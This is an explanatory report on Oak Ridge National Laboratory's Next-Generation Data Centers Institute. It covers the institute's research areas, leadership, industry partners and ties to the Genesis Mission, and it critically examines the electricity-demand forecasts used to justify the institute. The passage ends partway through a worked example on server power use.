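# Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Next-Generation Data Centers Institute

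## What Oak Ridge launched in February 2026

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, announced the Next-Generation Data Centers Institute (NGDCI), a research unit within the laboratory, on 26 February 2026. The institute coordinates the laboratory's work on AI data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies and governments train and run artificial intelligence. That work covers cooling the buildings, supplying them with electricity, protecting them from attack, and connecting them to the grid without causing problems for its other users. The laboratory says the institute supports the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program to speed up research with AI.

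Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave data centers' electricity use as its reason for launching the institute. Its launch release put their share of US electricity use at more than 4% and cited a forecast of as much as 17% by 2030. In October, *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reported a newer projection from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory of 9.5% to 15%. Even the low end would roughly double today's share.

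### The laboratory, and what "internal" means

Oak Ridge is one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. It began in 1943 as Clinton Laboratories, part of the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Its research now includes nuclear energy, isotopes, supercomputing, manufacturing and biology, according to Hahne (2026) in *It's really a pretty beautiful relationship*. KnoxTNToday's *Ann Bryant Weaver is COO at ORNL* describes Oak Ridge as the largest of the ten laboratories under the department's Office of Science.

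The federal government owns the laboratory, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it and picks its director. UT-Battelle is a joint company of the University of Tennessee and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research non-profit based in Ohio. Battelle's chief executive chaired UT-Battelle when it chose the current director, Stephen Streiffer, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported at the time. The university's president was the chair when it chose an earlier director in 2017, according to the University of Tennessee (2017).

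The institute is a grouping of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's own staff, whom its managers can organize as they see fit. The laboratory called it an "internal ORNL institute" that unites its existing expertise and facilities, and FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission* called it an "internal group". The laboratory announced no new building, separate agency or grants for outside researchers. By its description, people who study cooling, power electronics, computing and cybersecurity in different parts of the laboratory now work to a common agenda, and companies, utilities and states have a single point of contact. FedScoop reported the same week that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, by contrast, had just asked industry how to design, build and operate a computing center for AI, which is an early step toward buying one.

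Most of the equipment and tools the institute uses are older than it is. Oak Ridge already ran Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass a billion billion calculations per second. It also had a campus microgrid (a small local electricity network that can run apart from the main grid), a research center called GRID-C for testing grid equipment, and a planning tool called MEGA-DC that estimates how much data center growth costs and who bears the cost. Two more supercomputers for AI, Discovery and Lux, were on the way. Any results from these before February 2026 are Oak Ridge's, and are good evidence of what the institute can draw on but not of what it has added.

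The institute is separate from the Department of Energy's plan for large AI data centers on the Oak Ridge Reservation, the federal land around the laboratory, though the launch release mentions both. Lyons-Burt recounts that the department chose the reservation on 24 July 2025 as one of four sites for private developers. That October, it asked for proposals on two Oak Ridge parcels, of 95 and 150 acres. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was turning those proposals down and concentrating on Ohio and Kentucky, although a spokesman said it had not ruled Oak Ridge out. So the institute will not soon have a commercial AI data center nearby to study, although the launch release might have led readers to expect one.

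### From workshop to director

On 17–19 February 2026, before the institute launched, the laboratory held a workshop on power and security for data centers, with the third day reserved for optional tours. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Next-Gen Data Centers Power + Security Workshop* lists four objectives: to inform the "emerging" institute, which already had nearly its final name; to define research paths; to connect power engineering with cybersecurity; and to find partners who could carry laboratory inventions into industry.

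The agenda included a panel on flexible electricity use with speakers from the chip company NVIDIA, the Electric Power Research Institute and two utilities, Southern Company and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Tom King, a grid researcher at Oak Ridge, was to moderate it. Makers of electrical equipment such as Eaton, Infineon and Delta Electronics had a panel on power delivery inside data centers. Smaller groups would then discuss the state of the art in each field, where industry was going and what was missing, and a closing session would turn their answers into priorities for the Department of Energy and its laboratories. The opening remarks were to include a "key announcement", which may well have been about the institute, nine days before the public heard of it.

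FedScoop dated the public launch to Thursday, 26 February, and Collins covered it the next day in *ORNL Establishes Next Generation Data Centers Institute to Tackle AI Energy Demands*. The launch release names no director. King explains the institute's purpose in the release, which gives his existing title, "grid infrastructure crosscut lead". Oak Ridge National Laboratory later announced his appointment as director in *King named director of ORNL’s Next-Generation Data Centers Institute*.

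King is an electricity specialist who has held leadership posts at Oak Ridge for more than 20 years and directs its Grid Infrastructure Program. He recently served as a senior adviser on grid deployment at the Department of Energy. Before joining the laboratory, he managed programs at the department and worked in fossil-fuel power generation. In 2012 he was also director of innovation and industry at CURENT, a research center for monitoring and controlling the grid over wide areas, in a joint post with the University of Tennessee. The laboratory is just as strong in supercomputing and cooling research, and could have picked someone from either field. Robert Wagner, the associate laboratory director for energy science and technology, said King was chosen for his experience with industry, utilities and states, and that he expected the institute to help commercialize Oak Ridge's inventions faster.

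### A 100-megawatt data center

Readers need a few units and terms to judge what the institute proposes, and one example can illustrate them all.

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured in watts. A megawatt is a million watts. Energy is power added up over time, so if a data center's computers draw a steady 100 megawatts, they use 100 megawatt-hours in an hour, 2,400 in a day and 876,000 in a year. The utility, the company or public body that delivers electricity in the area, has to plan for both power and energy. Power determines how big the lines and transformers must be and whether there are enough power plants for the hottest afternoon of the year, while energy determines how much fuel those plants burn.

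In the launch release, the laboratory wrote that training a single large language model can take hundreds of megawatt-hours. Our example data center, at 100 megawatts, uses 500 megawatt-hours in five hours, and a training run that occupied all of it for one week would use 16,800. The laboratory's figure may be right for a modest model, but it is far too low for the kind of work that companies build data centers of this size to do. A 100-megawatt data center is no longer especially large. In Hahne's interview, John Flake, a research administrator at Louisiana State University, put Meta's data center in northern Louisiana at close to 5 gigawatts, nearly fifty times as much.

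The computers sit in racks, metal cabinets about the height of a tall person. If each rack draws 100 kilowatts (a tenth of a megawatt), a thousand racks draw the 100 megawatts. Electricity reaches the building as alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers can easily raise or lower its voltage. Chips run on direct current, which flows only one way, so equipment between the power line and the chip has to convert alternating current to direct current. This usually takes several steps, each of which turns a little of the electricity into heat.

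The power that the computing equipment itself draws is the IT load. It leaves out the cooling and the losses in power conversion before the electricity gets to the racks. In the example the IT load is 100 megawatts, and the whole building needs more than that. The usual measure of how much more is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy the data center uses ÷ energy its computing equipment uses

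If cooling, conversion losses and lighting add 20 megawatts to the steady 100-megawatt IT load, the building draws 120 megawatts and its PUE is 1.2. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. PUE doesn't measure how much useful computing the building produces, so a chip that does twice as many calculations on the same electricity doesn't change it.

One claim in the launch release looks doubtful. The laboratory says its cooling research aims to cut "energy and water use", which "can account for 40%–60% of a data center's total energy". Water use is not a share of energy, so the natural reading is that cooling can take 40% to 60% of the electricity. If cooling takes 40%, the computers get at most 60%, and the PUE is at least 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. If cooling takes 60%, the PUE is at least 2.5. The example building would then draw between 167 and 250 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of computers.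 Some old or badly run sites are like that, but new ones on the scale of our example should do much better, which leaves less for cooling research to save. Perfect cooling would save 150 of 250 megawatts in a building with a PUE of 2.5, while eliminating all overhead in one with a PUE of 1.2 would save 20 of 120.

### Six areas, or eight

The launch release divides the institute's research into six areas, while the institute's web page divides it into eight.

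| Research area | What the work is about | Among the release's six? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal management | Liquid cooling at the chip, including liquids that boil; reuse of waste heat | Yes |
| Power system architecture | Direct-current supply, new power electronics, energy storage | Yes |
| Grid integration | Data centers that steady the grid instead of straining it | Yes |
| Operations and load management | Software that adjusts computing, cooling and power use together | Yes |
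| Security | Designs that limit what a hacker could damage; encryption that should withstand quantum computers | Yes |
| Integrated systems modeling | Effects of AI data centers on energy, jobs, materials and industry | Yes |
| Laboratory as a test bed | Trials on the campus and on computer models of real facilities | No |
| Supply chain and critical materials | Better materials for cooling and electronics; weak points in hardware supply | No |

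The two extra rows cover supply chains and the use of the laboratory's computer models as a test bed. FedScoop's report of the launch already mentioned both, and supply chains had their own track at the workshop, so the extra rows are not evidence of growth. The notice of King's appointment divides the work differently again. It adds "decision sciences", treats the test bed as a method and leaves out supply chains. These look like three descriptions of the same work by people who had not settled on the headings.

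If the institute adds anything, it should be in how the areas work together. King said its purpose is to "design, test and validate systems as a whole", and the example shows why that could be worth doing. Suppose the grid is short of power on a hot afternoon, and the utility asks our data center to cut its use. Software pauses some training jobs, and the IT load falls from 100 megawatts to 70. The pumps and chillers now have too little heat to remove and need time to settle. The power equipment has to handle the sudden drop without tripping. The drop helps the utility if it happens over several minutes, but may upset the local voltage if it happens in a fraction of a second. Anyone who breaks into the system that sends the request can also switch those 30 megawatts on and off. A cooling engineer, a power engineer, a programmer and a security specialist could each do good work on their own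 part of this and still produce a data center that doesn't work well as a whole.

That is a sound argument for coordination, but an outsider can't easily tell whether coordination needs an institute or only a few people who talk to each other.

### The companies that welcomed it

Executives from four companies gave statements for the launch release. Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data center business, said AMD is working with Oak Ridge on computer designs that account for power use and support a stable grid. Ian Buck, NVIDIA's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, said his company had worked with the national laboratories for two decades and was excited to continue with the Genesis Mission and the institute. Hakan Yilmaz, president of Carrier Energy, said he looked forward to collaborating on cooling and waste heat recovery. Nathan Blom, Chemours' vice president of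 liquid cooling, said advanced methods such as two-phase cooling, in which a liquid boils at the hot surface, are "no longer optional" and that his company was thrilled to partner with Oak Ridge.

All four sell to the market that the institute studies. AMD and NVIDIA sell processors, and Frontier was built with AMD's. AMD also has a design for whole racks, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise is now shipping, according to *DCF Poll* (Vincent, 2026). NVIDIA's new qualification program sets technical requirements for the batteries and liquid cooling systems that other firms supply to AI data centers, according to *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026). Carrier sells cooling equipment, and Chemours makes fluids for it. Yilmaz also sits on the advisory committee of the laboratory's energy science and technology directorate, according to the release.

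It is not improper for Oak Ridge to work with these firms. A laboratory that wants industry to use its inventions has to work with the companies that would build them, and those companies know things about their products that Oak Ridge does not. But their statements are evidence of commercial interest and little else. Blom's remark is an engineering claim from someone whose job is to sell the solution, and it comes with no measurements. The release quotes no utility or data center operator, although they would have to buy and run whatever the institute develops. Utilities were, however, on the workshop agenda.

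### Money, staff and agreements

The launch release, the institute's web page and the notice of King's appointment give no budget, staff count or dated milestones, and they mention no signed agreement with a company. Pounds says the staff includes materials scientists, computer scientists and cybersecurity experts, but not how many. The closest thing to an outside commitment is Norrod's statement that AMD "is collaborating" with the laboratory, which it had been doing since long before the launch.

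The institute may have no published budget because it borrows staff from existing groups and runs on money those groups already have, leaving it little funding of its own to report. But outsiders cannot tell how much of its research is new and how much would have happened without it. A list of projects that began after February 2026, with their funding, would mostly answer that question.

Oak Ridge does have recent agreements in related fields. It signed a research partnership with Louisiana State University in January 2026, a month before the launch. Wagner told Hahne in September that the institute creates "strong opportunities" to work with the university, so joint projects may follow. In July the battery company Viridi announced a partnership with the laboratory on grid research, and Proctor (2026), in *Viridi BESS Installed at Oak Ridge Lab*, reported that one of its storage systems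 is now installed there. A large on-site battery could help researchers study how data centers and the grid affect each other, but the announced purpose is grid technology in general, and it would be wrong to credit the institute with the deal.

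## How the institute is connected to the Genesis Mission

The institute is connected to the Genesis Mission mostly by shared subject matter. The program's list of research challenges includes data centers and the grid, which the institute studies, and Oak Ridge as a whole does a lot of Genesis work. But President Trump's order creating the program does not mention the institute, and none of the nine Genesis projects that Oak Ridge leads is about data centers. Oak Ridge seems to have set up the institute on its own initiative, in a field the Department of Energy had just named as a priority.

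### What the president ordered

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363. In the order, published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he compared the mission with the Manhattan Project and made the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out. The president's science adviser leads the program overall and brings in other agencies.

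The Secretary's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. A materials scientist could, for example, find measurements from one laboratory and train a model on them with another laboratory's supercomputer. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could then choose the next experiment and send it to an automated laboratory. The platform should save researchers from arranging access to each piece separately.

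Trump's order gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges that AI might help to solve, 90 days to identify computers for the program and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. Within 270 days, or by 21 August 2026, the Secretary had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. The order provides no money. Much of it applies only "subject to available appropriations", which means Congress has to fund the work.

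The program's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The closest phrase in the order is "multiply the return on taxpayer investment". The Department of Energy stated the goal in December 2025, when it announced its first $320 million for the program, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). It repeated the goal two months later in its *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7% a year. The February announcement gives no measure of productivity and no starting year, so it will be hard to tell in the mid-2030s whether the program has succeeded.

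Some of the $320 million went to the American Science Cloud, the part of the platform that will host AI models and data for researchers. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a Department of Energy slide deck for applicants, lists Oak Ridge's supercomputing center at the top of its table of the cloud's first infrastructure partners. This is probably the laboratory's strongest tie to Genesis, and it is through a computing center much older than the institute.

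### The data center and grid challenges

Trump's order names six priority fields, from advanced manufacturing to semiconductors, but not data centers or the grid. The Department of Energy added both when it announced a list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, two weeks before the institute launched. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* has a page on each challenge, and two of the challenges overlap with the institute's work.

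| | Securing U.S. Leadership in Data Centers | Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The country needs new data center technology and better energy management fast enough to win the AI race, while consumers keep secure and affordable electricity | Data centers, factories and electrification are adding demand that the grid may lack the infrastructure to meet |
| Proposed AI solution | Digital twins (computer models that use a real facility's measurements) and test beds reduce the risk of new equipment and its grid connection; AI speeds up the models and searches millions of deployment scenarios | Machine learning on newly combined data speeds up grid planning, operations, security and interconnection, the process of connecting new customers and power plants |
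| Justification | The department can bring data center companies and utilities together; its laboratories have test beds and know both computing and flexible electricity use; Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has data on data centers' energy use | Utilities have the data but avoid risk, develop little technology and focus on their own regions; the department has computers and test sites, such as those at Idaho National Laboratory and the National Laboratory of the Rockies |
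| Expected impact | American leadership in AI, with electricity still reliable and affordable | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster; electricity cost and reliability at least 10% better |

Only the grid challenge includes numbers, and one of them differs between the department's documents. The improvement in cost and reliability is "at least 10%" in the full list but "up to 10 percent" in the February announcement. A 3% improvement would meet only the announcement's target.

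The institute's work on grid integration, load management and using the laboratory as a test bed fits these two pages well. Its other work fits less closely. Cooling and power electronics presumably count as "advanced data center technologies", a phrase the department does not define, and critical minerals have their own challenge.

Genesis and the institute also differ in purpose. Genesis pays for research that uses AI, so its data center challenge is about using AI to improve data centers. The institute aims to improve data centers by any means, many of which don't need AI. For example, an engineer who used ordinary experiments to design a better metal plate for cooling chips would serve the institute's purpose but might struggle to win a Genesis award. Applicants for the smaller awards had to show a research workflow that includes AI and test whether the AI gave any advantage.

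Neither page mentions Oak Ridge. The department did name one of the laboratory's reactors in its nuclear energy challenge, so it was willing to cite Oak Ridge facilities where it thought they mattered. Its officials may not have seen the laboratory as a leader on data centers when they wrote the list. But the facilities they named are examples, and an omission from two short pages is weak evidence of what they thought.

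The institute's launch two weeks later was probably not a response to the list. The laboratory held its workshop for the "emerging" institute only five days after the department announced the challenges, and must have begun planning well before that. However, Oak Ridge may have known about the list in advance.

### Whether the institute belongs to the program

In its launch release, Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the institute and the Genesis Mission as two efforts going on at the same time, rather than calling the institute a project "under the Genesis Mission". It wrote that the launch "comes as the federal government is advancing its own national initiative". On its web page, the laboratory calls the institute "laboratory-led".

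Trump's order does not formally tie the institute to the mission, since it names no individual laboratory or data center program. A line in the department's budget would be another formal tie, but the laboratory's announcements about the institute don't mention one. The department's Office of Science, which oversees Oak Ridge, shares responsibility for the data center challenge with the Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation. Either office could pay for institute research out of its ordinary programs without calling it Genesis.

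The institute supports the Genesis Mission by working on two of its challenges, and the department describes Genesis as an effort across all 17 of its laboratories. In that loose sense, the institute could be described as "under" the mission. But so could most of Oak Ridge's work on computers, fusion or materials, so the phrase would give a reader very little information. It would mean more if the institute had won a Genesis award.

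### The awards

In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited proposals for $293 million in awards, on topics that included data centers and the grid. Small teams could ask for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test an idea, and larger teams for $6 million to $15 million over three years. More than 5,000 submissions arrived in six weeks, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

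The department announced 278 selections on 22 July at a summit in Washington. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The largest is a $60 million project on nuclear energy. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) states that selection only opens negotiations and that the department can still withdraw any award.

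In the same week, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion for Genesis. This is a total of federal commitments, not the funding for the 278 projects, and more than 15 agencies contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The $293 million in the department's call is less than 6% of that total. The White House also named some of the program's challenges, including the one on the grid but not the one on data centers.

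In July, the Department of Energy selected Oak Ridge to lead nine Genesis Mission projects, and the lab is taking part in 32 more, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*. Two of the nine are about fusion and three are about water, rivers and soil. The other four cover manufacturing materials, rare earth elements, network traffic between automated laboratories, and low-energy AI, so none of the nine is about data centers.

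The low-energy project is the closest to the institute's concerns. Its leader, Prasanna Date, plans to analyze scientific data with neuromorphic computing, which imitates how nerve cells signal each other. If this worked on a large scale, data centers might use less electricity to get the same results, but the project deals with computing rather than the buildings that house it. The laboratory did not list the 32 partner projects in its announcement, so researchers from the institute may be working on one of them.

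At least one of the July awards is for research on data centers. It went to "Dispatchable Data Centers", a project led by University of Utah computer scientist Rohan Basu Roy, according to the Price College of Engineering's *Price Engineering Researchers Among First Class of Genesis Mission Awardees* (2026). Grid operators call a power plant dispatchable if they can turn it up or down when they need to. Basu Roy wants to use AI to shift computing work so that a data center's power demand can be adjusted too. This is close to what the institute calls operations and load management, so Genesis is funding research on one of the institute's topics at another institution.

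The grid is a bigger part of the program. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads GridFM 2.0, a project to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. The department features the project in its summary of the program's first year. Another AI project for the grid was under way before the July awards.

In October the Department of Energy added six small awards and 12 large ones. The large awards total $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). They fund projects including a digital twin of a fusion device and an AI system for managing underground heat. The department now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.

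The institute could still get Genesis Mission funding. Teams that won small awards can apply for large ones, with a first deadline of 17 December 2026. One of these teams may want the institute as a partner for its access to a supercomputer and equipment for testing grid hardware. The department also accepts new applications after its deadlines, although it may decline them without review.

### Contributions from companies

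Companies support the program through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the Department of Energy set up to match firms, universities and laboratories and to run working groups. In July the Department of Energy (2026) put its partners' commitments at more than $800 million. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that the figure had reached $2.4 billion by October, with NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. By late November it was $2.5 billion.

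Most of this is not cash. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reported that Microsoft, for example, had pledged $60 million, made up of $40 million in credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million in help with engineering and adoption. Such credits are more useful to a scientist who needs computing time than to an institute that wants to buy pumps, transformers and test equipment. They also probably cost the companies less than their face value.

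On the program's first anniversary, 24 November 2026, the department reported 297 projects at 369 institutions, 33 challenges and 20 participating agencies. These numbers measure activity, and the program could reach them without making research more productive. It is too early to expect much more than activity, because a nine-month project from the July selection will run until at least April 2027.

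### Lux and Discovery

The department's anniversary list also includes Lux, a new supercomputer for AI at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux, calls it the first big addition to the department's computing for Genesis. A larger machine called Discovery will follow. The institute should help to run both, so they may be its most practical link to the program.

Oak Ridge had already chosen the suppliers and chips for its own machine, Lux, by February, when Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still asking industry about an AI computing center, according to FedScoop. Oak Ridge developed Lux with AMD, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oracle's cloud division. The machine uses AMD's MI355X graphics processors, which do the many parallel calculations that AI needs, and AMD's general-purpose processors and networking equipment. AMD and the department are both investing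 in it. TechRadar's *AMD and the US government sign $1 billion deal* gives a combined figure of $1 billion for Lux and Discovery.

AMD originally planned to deploy Lux in early 2026. In July Oak Ridge was still installing it, and AMD expected funded projects to start on it in October. On 16 November Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, at number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as live. In its anniversary summary, the department praises the laboratory for bringing Lux online "in less than a year", which is quick for a supercomputer but at least six months later than AMD first planned.

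The ranking is a rough guide to Lux's size but a limited one to its AI performance. In the Top500 test, computers solve a huge set of equations using high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses lower precision, which lets a chip do far more calculations in the same time. A machine built for AI can therefore be more useful for AI work than its rank suggests.

For the institute, the kind of work Lux does may matter more than its speed. Lux will run both conventional simulations and cloud-style AI services, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. A simulation usually waits in a queue and then runs for a set time, so operators can roughly predict its demand for electricity. An AI service's electricity use can rise and fall with its users' requests. Commercial data centers run many such services, so the institute could learn things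 about them from Lux that it cannot learn from Frontier. By early December, Lux had been running for only a few weeks, too short a time for the institute to have learned much from it.

Discovery, an exascale machine like Frontier, is due in 2028. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build it with AMD processors. The laboratory and its suppliers had settled Lux's main components before the institute existed, but the institute's researchers may still have time to influence how the laboratory cools Discovery, supplies it with power and manages its demand on the grid.

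## The electricity forecasts used to justify the institute

Oak Ridge justified the institute partly with a forecast that data centers could use "as high as 17%" of US electricity by 2030. That wording is accurate, but it leaves out the low end of the forecast range, 9%. Newer forecasts also show rapid growth, so the case for studying data centers doesn't depend on the 17% figure. The other figures in the launch release vary in quality, and two of them understate the growth.

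### Where the 17% comes from

The laboratory took the figure from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organization that electric utilities largely fund. EPRI's researchers list the data centers that companies are running, building or planning in each state. They then assume that some share of the unfinished projects will be running by 2030. The scenarios in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) differ in how many projects get finished:

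| Scenario | Projects under construction | Projects in advanced planning | Projects in early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The high scenario assumes that no project in advanced planning will fail for lack of money, chips or a grid connection. The percentages are assumptions, and EPRI says one of the biggest uncertainties is whether companies will build what they announce.

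EPRI's estimates have risen quickly. *Powering Intelligence* (May 2024) used a simpler method. It assumed that data centers' electricity use would grow by 3.7%, 5%, 10% or 15% a year and all other use by 1%, which gave data centers shares of 4.6%, 5.0%, 6.8% and 9.1% in 2030. *Large Load Literature Review* (Srinivasan and Frick, 2025) reports that EPRI's range was 5% to 11% by October 2024. EPRI's lowest 2026 scenario is about as high as its highest from May 2024. EPRI attributes the increase mainly to a surge in projects announced or under construction over the previous 18 months.

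Oak Ridge National Laboratory had used a much lower figure a few weeks before the launch. On the web page for its February workshop, it wrote that data centers could account for "nearly one-tenth" of US electricity demand by 2030. It gave no source, but the 9.1% at the top of EPRI's May 2024 range would fit. EPRI published new scenarios in February 2026, so the laboratory may have updated its number to the top of the new range.

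### From percentages to gigawatts

Percentages hide how much electricity is at stake. EPRI estimates that US data centers used 177 to 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours) and will use roughly 380 to 790 in 2030. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power they would draw:

- Low scenario, 9%: 380 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 43 gigawatts
- High scenario, 17%: 790 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 90 gigawatts

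The 2024 average was between 20 and 22 gigawatts, so even the low scenario doubles it. The two scenarios differ by 47 gigawatts, equivalent to about 390 of the 100-megawatt example data centers with a PUE of 1.2. Research on cooling or power supply would be worthwhile in either scenario, but planning a country's power plants for the wrong one would be very expensive.

These averages are lower than the gigawatt figures in most news stories, which usually refer to capacity, the most power that equipment could draw. *Powering Intelligence* gives 56 to 132 gigawatts of computing capacity for the same scenarios. The report recommends treating the announced capacity of new projects as a "pipeline indicator" and not a forecast of peak demand. New data centers fill up over several years, and their actual peak is typically well below the stated maximum.

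A national average is also a poor guide to where the strain will be. Data centers already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and Blanford and colleagues expect that share to reach 39% to 57% by 2030.

### What newer forecasts add

The most detailed forecast since the launch is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, published in June 2026. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start from shipments of computing equipment instead of lists of building projects. They estimate how many machines of each kind will be running, multiply by their average power, and then by PUE to include cooling and other overhead. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of US electricity. The full range is 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, or 9.5% to 15.3%.

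This forecast gives a lower percentage than EPRI's (15.3% against 17%) but more electricity (843 terawatt-hours against 790), because the two groups divide by different national totals. Smith and colleagues use a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whose warnings about grid reliability Oak Ridge also cites. It implies national use of about 5,500 terawatt-hours in 2030, while EPRI's figures imply only 4,200 to 4,650. Divided by EPRI's larger total, Berkeley's central estimate would be 14%. Berkeley's researchers also leave out cryptocurrency mining, which EPRI counts. So although 17% is a top figure, the electricity it represents is within the range of a careful forecast made by another method.

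Other forecasters have also raised their estimates. S&P Global (2026) now expects data centers to need 183 gigawatts of grid power in 2030, up from the 117 it forecast in June 2025. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, raised its forecast by 52% to 118 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive, and a second method based on chip deliveries gave 42 gigawatts more. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts energy use of 728 terawatt-hours in its base case. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) gives a lower forecast of 10% to 14% of US generation in 2030, and its high case reaches 18% only in 2035.

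| Forecast for 2030 | Share of US electricity | Terawatt-hours | Average gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, May 2024 | 4.6%–9.1% | – | – |
| Srinivasan and Frick, citing EPRI, October 2024 | 5%–11% | – | – |
| EPRI, February 2026 | 9%–17% | 380–790 | 43–90 |
| Rhodium Group, April 2026 | 10%–14% | – | – |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | 9.5%–15.3% | 521–843 | 59–96 |
| S&P Global, base forecast | – | 728 | 83 |

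The International Energy Agency (IEA) is more cautious. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that total US electricity use, including homes and factories, will grow by a little over 420 terawatt-hours in five years. In Berkeley's central estimate, data centers alone add about that much between 2025 and 2030. Both could be right only if all other use stayed roughly flat, but the national forecast that Berkeley's researchers adopted has that use growing by 24% from 2024 to 2030.

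### The other figures in the release

The statement that data centers use "more than 4%" of US electricity is correct but out of date. The Department of Energy gave 4.4% for 2023, and Smith and colleagues give 4.7% for 2024. They estimate growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring use in 2026 to about 300 terawatt-hours, or around 7%. Estimates differ even for 2025. Berkeley's growth rate implies about 234 terawatt-hours, while S&P Global estimated 366.

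Stephen Streiffer, the laboratory's director, said in the release that the electricity AI data centers need should "double or triple in the coming decade". He gave no source. The phrase resembles the headline of the Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024), but the department was writing about all data centers and expected their demand to double or triple by 2028. Doubling in ten years requires growth of 7% a year, and tripling requires 12%. Berkeley's central estimate is growth of about 22% a year to 2030, and AI's share of the total is rising. Streiffer's statement also conflicts with the 17% in the same release, since a rise from 4% to 17% means roughly quadrupling in a few years. Because the mistake weakens the laboratory's case, it looks like loose wording rather than an attempt to exaggerate.

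The statement that training one large language model can take "hundreds of megawatt-hours" is out of date for frontier models, the most capable ones. *Scaling Intelligence*, an August 2025 study by EPRI and the research group Epoch AI, estimated that training such a model takes 100 to 150 megawatts, according to a summary by Srinivasan and Frick. At that power, a 30-day run would use 72,000 to 108,000 megawatt-hours. The study's estimate is for peak power, so a real run would use somewhat less energy, but it is also more than a year old. Its forecast for 2028 was 1 to 2 gigawatts per run.

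Training also accounts for less of AI's electricity use than the laboratory's example suggests. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use 20% in 2030. The rest goes to inference, or running finished models for users.

The $7 trillion is rounded from an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey. *The cost of compute*, published in April 2025, estimates that data centers worldwide would require $6.7 trillion by 2030 to keep up with demand, including $5.2 trillion for AI. Oak Ridge wrote that spending "will reach" $7 trillion, which presents an estimate of the spending needed as a prediction. McKinsey's scenarios for AI alone range from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion, and many of the executives it interviewed were hesitant to invest at the highest level.

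Actual spending makes McKinsey's total plausible. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and should rise another 75% in 2026, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. But most of McKinsey's total is for chips and other computing hardware. About $1.5 trillion is for power, cooling, electrical equipment and network connections, the category closest to the institute's work.

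### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters who start from planned projects have to guess which ones will be built. A developer may ask several utilities to power the same data center and then build it wherever it gets the best offer, so adding up the requests counts that data center several times. The consultancy Grid Strategies, cited by Srinivasan and Frick, estimates that utilities' combined forecast of about 90 gigawatts for data centers in 2030 is roughly 25 gigawatts too high. Discounting planned projects, as EPRI does, reduces this problem, but nobody knows how large the discount should be.

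Counting chips avoids double-counted buildings but requires another guess, about how hard the chips work. Suppose an AI server draws 8 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle. If it is busy 20% of the time, its average is:

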